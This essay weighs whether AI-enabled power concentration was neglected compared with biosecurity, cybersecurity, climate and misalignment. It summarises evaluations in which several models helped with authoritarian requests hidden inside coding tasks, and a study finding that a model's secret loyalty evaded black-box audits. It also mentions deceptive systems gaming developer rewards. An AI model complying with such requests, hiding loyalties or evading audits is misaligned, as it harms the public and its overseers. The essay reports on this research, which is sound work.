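Two equally crowded fields can still deserve different treatment. Politics differs from biosecurity and cybersecurity in several ways that might have justified leaving it alone, but only some of them concern neglectedness. A reason doesn't concern neglectedness if it would still hold when nobody else worked on the problem. For example, someone who avoids politics because the work would look partisan would avoid it even if there were no political scientists.

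Two possible reasons for the different treatment depend on other people's work. Political institutions might already cover the part of the problem that AI creates, or they might take it up in time without prompting. Four other reasons would hold whether or not that were true: technical newcomers might have little to add, their work might be partisan or backfire, powerful opponents might defeat it, and the harm might be smaller or less likely than human extinction.

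### What the established fields leave out

The best argument for treating politics differently is that tyranny, its worst case, has been near the centre of the established field since Plato. In contrast, Zabel found biosecurity specialists reluctant to discuss events with more than a million deaths, and security firms had no customers for defences against their own software. A funder might therefore expect to find an unexplored worst case in biology but not in politics.

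Those writers, though, studied how rulers win and keep the cooperation of other people. Some of that knowledge carries over. Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have been enough for a coup when its leaders could stop other forces from intervening, so a person who controlled only part of an automated army might also succeed. Other lessons don't carry over. For example, a strike has no effect on a government that doesn't need workers. 80,000 Hours accepts that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but points out that the existing checks and balances were designed for a world that runs on human labour.

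The clearest gap was in testing AI models. In spring 2026 the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall wrote in *The Dictatorship Eval* that biosecurity researchers tested whether models would help make pathogens and cybersecurity researchers tested whether they would help with attacks, but that nobody had systematically measured how models respond to requests for political power. Hall was introducing his own test, so he had an interest in stressing its novelty. But *PowerBench*, by a separate group, also says that earlier work on people who use AI to seek power was largely theoretical. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities was more than two years old by the time Hall wrote.

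This is a reason to enter all three fields, and the evidence for it is about as good in politics as in biosecurity. If political scientists had already been testing models in 2023, the argument that relied on existing institutions would have been somewhat persuasive.

### Whether others would act in time

Neglectedness also depends on expected future effort, and people at risk of losing power have a reason to resist. 80,000 Hours expects voters, civil society and the media to try very hard to keep their power if they can tell what is happening.

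Anyone who left politics to the people with most to lose had even more reason to leave ordinary cybersecurity to its customers, because companies already pay for protection. Biosecurity is the only one of the three fields to which this reasoning clearly doesn't apply, since future generations can't act for themselves. Safety funders could answer that they chose security work that customers don't pay for, but they could have made the same argument for political work that others left undone.

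If about 40 people work on AI-enabled power concentration and 250 on AI-enabled cyberattacks, logarithmic returns make an extra person 6.25 times as useful on power concentration, other things being equal. If q is the probability that others will solve the political problem in time whatever that person does, the advantage shrinks to 6.25 × (1 − q). A funder would therefore need to be 84% sure that others will solve it to consider an extra person equally useful in either field. This assumes that nobody would respond to cyberattacks without prompting. Many companies would, so the funder would need to be more than 84% sure.

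Recent work on AI and politics gives some evidence of how quickly the established field responds. *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy* (Gilson, 2026) reports that Hall launched a research lab on the subject late in 2025. He was responding to the arrival of capable coding agents, which both convinced him that AI would transform politics and let him do research faster. The lab publishes something new every week because Hall thinks AI companies change their models too fast for researchers to rely on academic journals alone. Others have since built on his work. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) uses 96 requests adapted from his test to examine whether theories of authoritarian censorship can explain what models refuse.

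So political scientists did take up the subject, about two years after safety funders and developers had begun testing models for biological and cyber risks. Taeku Lee has asked his profession to consider doing more than study power, which suggests that Hall is unusual. Delay could also do more harm in politics. A company can restore a hacked network, but a ruler with an automated army might never lose control of it. 80,000 Hours worries that secrecy, biased AI advisers and the speed of events could keep people from noticing until it was too late, and that elections might come too slowly to have much influence.

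Expected future effort by others is therefore some reason to leave power concentration to them, but it is a stronger reason to leave cyberattacks to the security industry.

### What technical newcomers can add

AI safety researchers know how to train and test models, and developers sometimes give them access to models before release. Few virologists or security firms had both the skill and the access. These are much less useful in ordinary politics, where an election lawyer, for example, can do work that a programmer is poorly qualified to do. This is a strong reason for AI safety researchers to test models for bioweapons risk rather than campaign in an election, and it would be just as strong if nobody else campaigned.

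This is a much weaker reason to ignore AI-enabled power concentration, where much of the work is technical. The most direct example is auditing a model for signs that it secretly favours a person or company, by questioning it, studying its behaviour and examining its training data. Current methods are unreliable. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that questioning a model rarely exposed a hidden loyalty, although checking its training data worked better. Because the problem is unsolved, people with technical skills have a reason to work on it. Davidson and colleagues also want AI companies' security to hold against the companies' own senior executives, which would extend the work AI security specialists already do to keep out thieves.

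In a second example, from March 2026, Hall gave five leading models 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian governments. The scenarios had six levels of difficulty, from an open request to an aim hidden inside a programming task. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every open request, while Grok 4 complied with half of them and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. At the hardest level, Hall asked for routine changes to software that plainly served a repressive purpose, and all five models complied almost every time. For example, GPT-5.4 repaired a fault in a social credit database without questioning the database's purpose. AI judges scored the responses, and Hall had not yet checked a sample of the scores against human ratings.

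Later tests found similar weaknesses on a larger scale. *PowerBench* covered 24 models, which refused 3% of requests to gain power at nobody's expense and 24% of requests to take it from someone else. They refused 14% of requests to take power from an individual and 41% of requests to take it from a whole society, but still helped with most of the latter. *AuAu* (2026) examined 17 models and found most of them "trivially steerable" towards promoting authoritarianism.

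At least one developer has used such work. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, Hall's lab, Free Systems, reported that the company was training and evaluating its models with his test. The lab has an interest in saying so, but it cited Anthropic's own documentation.

Hall is a political economist, so his success also suggests that the established field could do part of the technical work without AI safety researchers. Virologists could likewise question released chatbots on their own. This work has similar limits in both fields. Hall acknowledges that testing a public model can't reveal what a company's chief executive could do by changing it. He thinks restraining the executive requires rules outside the model that the company can't rewrite alone, and political scientists know more than programmers about writing such rules. AI safety researchers and political scientists therefore need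 each other, as AI safety researchers and virologists do in biosecurity.

Technical people had less to work on in the field of political power before language models became capable. A funder in 2015 could have supported theory about who would control advanced AI, but there was no model in wide use whose loyalties anyone needed to audit. A lack of suitable projects may have been a fair reason to stay out of the field then, but it no longer was by 2026.

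### Partisanship and backfire

A funder that appears to favour one political party may lose the other party's cooperation on everything else, including pandemics and AI. That would be a serious loss for organisations that need governments of every kind to listen to them.

The risk of backfire does less to set politics apart, because work on pathogens and AI agents carries it too, and people in both fields took precautions and went ahead. 80,000 Hours recommends similar care in work on power, noting that someone who wants to seize power would find it harder to misuse an audit or a transparency rule than a detailed study of how a takeover might work. If such precautions are enough to justify work on pathogens, the possibility of backfire alone can't justify staying out of politics.

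Concern about partisanship can justify staying out of election campaigns, but it doesn't justify failing to check models for hidden loyalties. Even neutral research can produce politically awkward results, though. *PowerBench* found that models were slightly more willing to help people in other countries take power from the United States than to help American users take power from others. This was true of models from both American and Chinese developers. An American official could easily call that a political bias and demand its removal.

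People also disagree about what a model should refuse. Hall gives the example of an official who asks for help scoring how engaged citizens are. The request could be ordinary administration or the beginning of repression, and the model may not have enough context to distinguish the two. Some would say that a private company should not overrule an elected government. Biologists also argue about what models should refuse, but almost everyone agrees that releasing a deadly virus is wrong. There is much less agreement about when a leader has taken too much power.

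These are good reasons to avoid elections and choose projects that protect people on every side, as Longview Philanthropy did in its call for proposals. They don't depend on whether political scientists have studied the subject.

### Powerful opponents

Biosecurity and cybersecurity also have adversaries who adapt, since a pathogen's designer can work around vaccines and state hackers can adjust to new defences. In politics, however, the dangerous person may be the one who has to approve the safeguard, and a head of state may be able to repeal the limits on his own power. Davidson and colleagues concede that there is "a real risk" of a powerful leader removing many of the safeguards they propose.

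Davidson and colleagues have several replies. Some safeguards, including government oversight and contract terms that the technology enforces, can't be removed by one person acting alone. Others become harder to remove once they work well and people have accepted the case for them. A leader who never sees a clear opportunity may never consider a coup. Most powerful people would also lose if a rival took control, so they have reason to agree on limits in advance. These replies are plausible, but nobody has tested them against a determined leader with advanced AI, and the history of democratic backsliding is discouraging.

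If opponents made power concentration less than about a sixth as tractable as AI-enabled cyberattacks, the advantage of its smaller workforce would be cancelled. A sixfold difference is well within the range that people who make these comparisons consider normal, and nobody yet knows how tractable power concentration is. A funder could defensibly stay out or pay for a few small projects to find out, and neither choice depends on the number of political scientists.

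### Severity and likelihood

A dictatorship might eventually end, unlike extinction. 80,000 Hours also lists reasons why even permanent rule by a few might be bearable. AI could make most people rich, and rulers with no fear of losing power would have less reason to censor or torture. It doesn't find these arguments compelling. But the belief that an AI takeover was both more likely and worse than a human one is among the best-documented reasons for the earlier lack of interest in human takeovers, because Davidson cited both the likelihood and the severity in 2025.

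By this standard, engineered pandemics deserved attention and cyberattacks deserved the least. Safety researchers entered cybersecurity largely because hacking could lead to something worse, such as a political takeover. 80,000 Hours describes how a company or country with a strong lead in hacking could disable many military AI systems at once, or use them to stage a coup. Part of the case for working on cybersecurity therefore depends on taking power concentration seriously.

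Applying the standard now also leads to a different conclusion. An AI-run government could pursue a dead ruler's aims indefinitely, and if it controlled the whole world, it would have no outside rival to defeat it. In its 2026 ranking, 80,000 Hours listed loss of control over AI, AI-enabled power concentration and engineered pandemics as its top three problems, "nearly tied".

Severity and tractability would need to differ greatly to outweigh the current difference in headcount. AI safety has about 27 times as many people as power concentration, so an extra person would be equally useful in either field if human takeover were, say, three times less tractable and nine times less important than AI takeover. Many researchers may have believed something like that in 2015, and some still do.

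Anyone who accepted two or three of these four reasons could justify leaving political power alone without adding that political scientists already study it. Neither Critch nor Davidson mentioned political scientists' work when explaining their colleagues' behaviour.

### Climate change: the other crowded cause

An unnecessary reason does little harm by itself. It becomes selective if the people who give it would have rejected it when applied to a cause they liked. Motives are hard to observe, but three signs of selective use would appear in published work. The method of counting changes between fields without a stated reason, the reasons appear only after the choice, or the standard is not applied to a favoured cause. None of these is proof, because people often have a good reason before they write it down.

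Climate change is a useful comparison because effective altruists set it aside as crowded for reasons that had nothing to do with political scientists. 80,000 Hours' *Climate change* puts spending at over $640 billion a year, compared with about $1 billion for preventing catastrophic pandemics and $10–50 million for reducing risks from AI. Like the newer comparison in 80,000 Hours' ranking guide, this one sets spending on a whole field against spending on only the worst cases in another. Using the same passage's figure of $3 billion for biosecurity in general reduces the gap from 640-fold to about 210-fold.

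An earlier version of the climate profile handled this better. *Updated Climate Change Problem Profile* (Hare Robertson, 2019) quotes the 2016 text, in which 80,000 Hours estimated spending at $100 billion to $1 trillion. It then cut the figure to a tenth, partly because much of the money did not go to the extreme risks. It kept the rest because it argued that most existing climate work carried over to those risks, since reducing emissions disproportionately lowers the chance of extreme warming and so was already a reasonable way to prevent the worst case. Gregory Lewis made a similar adjustment for pandemics. 80,000 Hours made no such adjustment when it said that political scientists and politicians already put great effort into democracy.

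Applying the 2016 discount reduces the $640 billion to $64 billion, which is still 64 times the figure for catastrophic pandemics. Mixing the counts therefore explains only part of the difference.

80,000 Hours objected to prioritizing climate change on grounds of scale as well as crowding. It guesses that the chance of climate change directly causing extinction is below one in a million, and that its contribution to other threats is perhaps one in 10,000. That would make it more than ten times less likely than pandemics or nuclear war to end humanity, so it would rank lower even with equal funding. 80,000 Hours still points readers to parts of the field it considers neglected, such as clean energy technology and research on how warming interacts with other catastrophes. It treated democracy the same way, counting the whole field and then naming a few gaps, which suggests that it didn't invent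 a special rule for politics. But climate and democracy are both popular, politically contested causes, so the comparison can't rule out that 80,000 Hours is wary of such causes in general.

Hare Robertson objected that neglectedness should depend on how much a problem needs. He cited a United Nations statement that the world must increase its efforts three- to fivefold to limit warming to 1.5°C. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, defines neglectedness similarly, by asking whether a problem is getting the response it deserves. Sanjay's high rating for American democracy relied on the same idea. This definition reverses the usual ranking, making climate change more neglected than American medical countermeasures, whose budgets cover about half of what the agencies say they need. But it doesn't show what a donor's next dollar would achieve.

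His argument about tractability is better. One research project estimated that 80 solutions would cost $29.6 trillion over 30 years, while climate investment at its existing rate would total $13.9 trillion. Doubling that investment could therefore pay for a large part of the solutions. He acknowledged many flaws in the calculation, but concluded that 80,000 Hours had rated the problem at least ten times less solvable than it was. An argument of this kind could justify more work on a problem that already receives a good deal of attention, but supporters of democracy work rarely offered one.

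### Misalignment: entering next to a large field

AI safety researchers took up misalignment even though machine learning was already a large field. Counting the whole field would include everyone who builds advanced AI. 80,000 Hours estimates that under 10,000 people do research on the most advanced systems, and that about 1,000 work on alignment and control. The difference in spending is far larger, with hundreds of billions of dollars a year going to more powerful AI and about $1 billion to alignment and control.

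AI safety researchers did not count the whole AI field as work on safety, although there was a case for doing so. Companies can't easily sell a system that ignores its instructions, and some of their employees expect to solve alignment in the normal course of building AI. The argument for leaving democracy to political institutions is the same. 80,000 Hours gives two reasons for rejecting the argument in the case of AI. Developers can only reward behaviour that looks good to them, which a deceptive system could learn to produce, and competition tempts companies to cut corners. Ordinary machine learning can also make the problem worse by making systems more powerful.

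Much political spending has a similar defect. Campaign money mostly helps one side win power, and only some political spending goes towards limiting what the winner can do. Rival campaigns do restrain each other, so their spending probably has some carry-over. Even so, a researcher who excludes most of machine learning from the count for misalignment has a comparable reason to exclude most campaign spending from the count for power concentration.

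### The signs across all seven cases

| Case | Did the count change without a stated reason? | Did the reasons come after the choice? | Did a favoured cause escape the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | No; funders defended each count | Partly; the worst-case threshold came after entry | Yes; philanthropy passed the level that Berger had considered crowded |
| AI-enabled bioweapons | No; counts of the field played little part | No | Only if the size of biosecurity should have counted |
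| AI-enabled cyberattacks | No; advisers said which work they were leaving out | Partly; Chaver's headcount came after entry | Yes, compared with democracy |
| Defending democracy | Yes | Unclear; the main profile has no date | No; 80,000 Hours applied it |
| AI-enabled power concentration | No; 80,000 Hours said why it counted narrowly | Yes, for explanations of the earlier silence | Partly; since 2025, 80,000 Hours has not estimated carry-over |
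| Climate change | Partly; the later comparison mixes two counts | No sign of it | No |
| Misalignment | No; the narrow count had a reason | No sign of it | Only if machine learning carries over |

The democracy profile is the clearest example of an unexplained change, because 80,000 Hours didn't say why a large established field should matter more there than in information security.

Of the favoured causes, biosecurity comes closest to having been exempted from the neglectedness standard, because funders stayed after philanthropic funding had passed the level at which Berger considered a field crowded. They had switched to counting only work on worst-case scenarios. If they had made the same switch for political power and counted only work on permanent dictatorship, that problem would have looked neglected too.

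### Innocent explanations

Different people made most of these judgments. Berger was choosing causes for a funder, OpenAI's staff were testing their own product, and those who called democracy crowded were mostly individuals on a discussion forum. 80,000 Hours is the exception, because it published advice on all three fields. It also ranks problems within one framework, and readers use the rankings to compare causes, so it has more reason than a loose community to keep its counts comparable.

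80,000 Hours also acknowledges that its views have changed several times in 15 years. *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) contrasted biosecurity and AI safety, which by then had well-developed fields, with issues such as the moral status of digital minds, which had only dozens of full-time workers. 80,000 Hours thought the extreme neglectedness of such issues made progress on them especially valuable. Within about a year it had given AI-enabled power concentration its highest rating, partly for the same reason. The democracy profile may date from an earlier stage of its thinking.

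Unfamiliarity with politics is a less convincing excuse, because the insider's curse that Lizka described should have led outsiders to underestimate the existing effort and take up the work too readily. Instead, some members of the community assumed that plenty of capable people were already working on it. This may be because everyone sees election campaigns and protests, while few people outside public health notice disease surveillance. But campaigns and protests are a poor guide to how many people are trying to stop someone from seizing power with AI.

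The one clear inconsistency may not have had much effect. If 80,000 Hours had cut its estimate of the effort going into democracy to a tenth, as it did for climate spending in 2016, democracy would have scored two points higher on neglectedness. 80,000 Hours requires a four-point lead before it is reasonably confident that one problem is better to work on than another.
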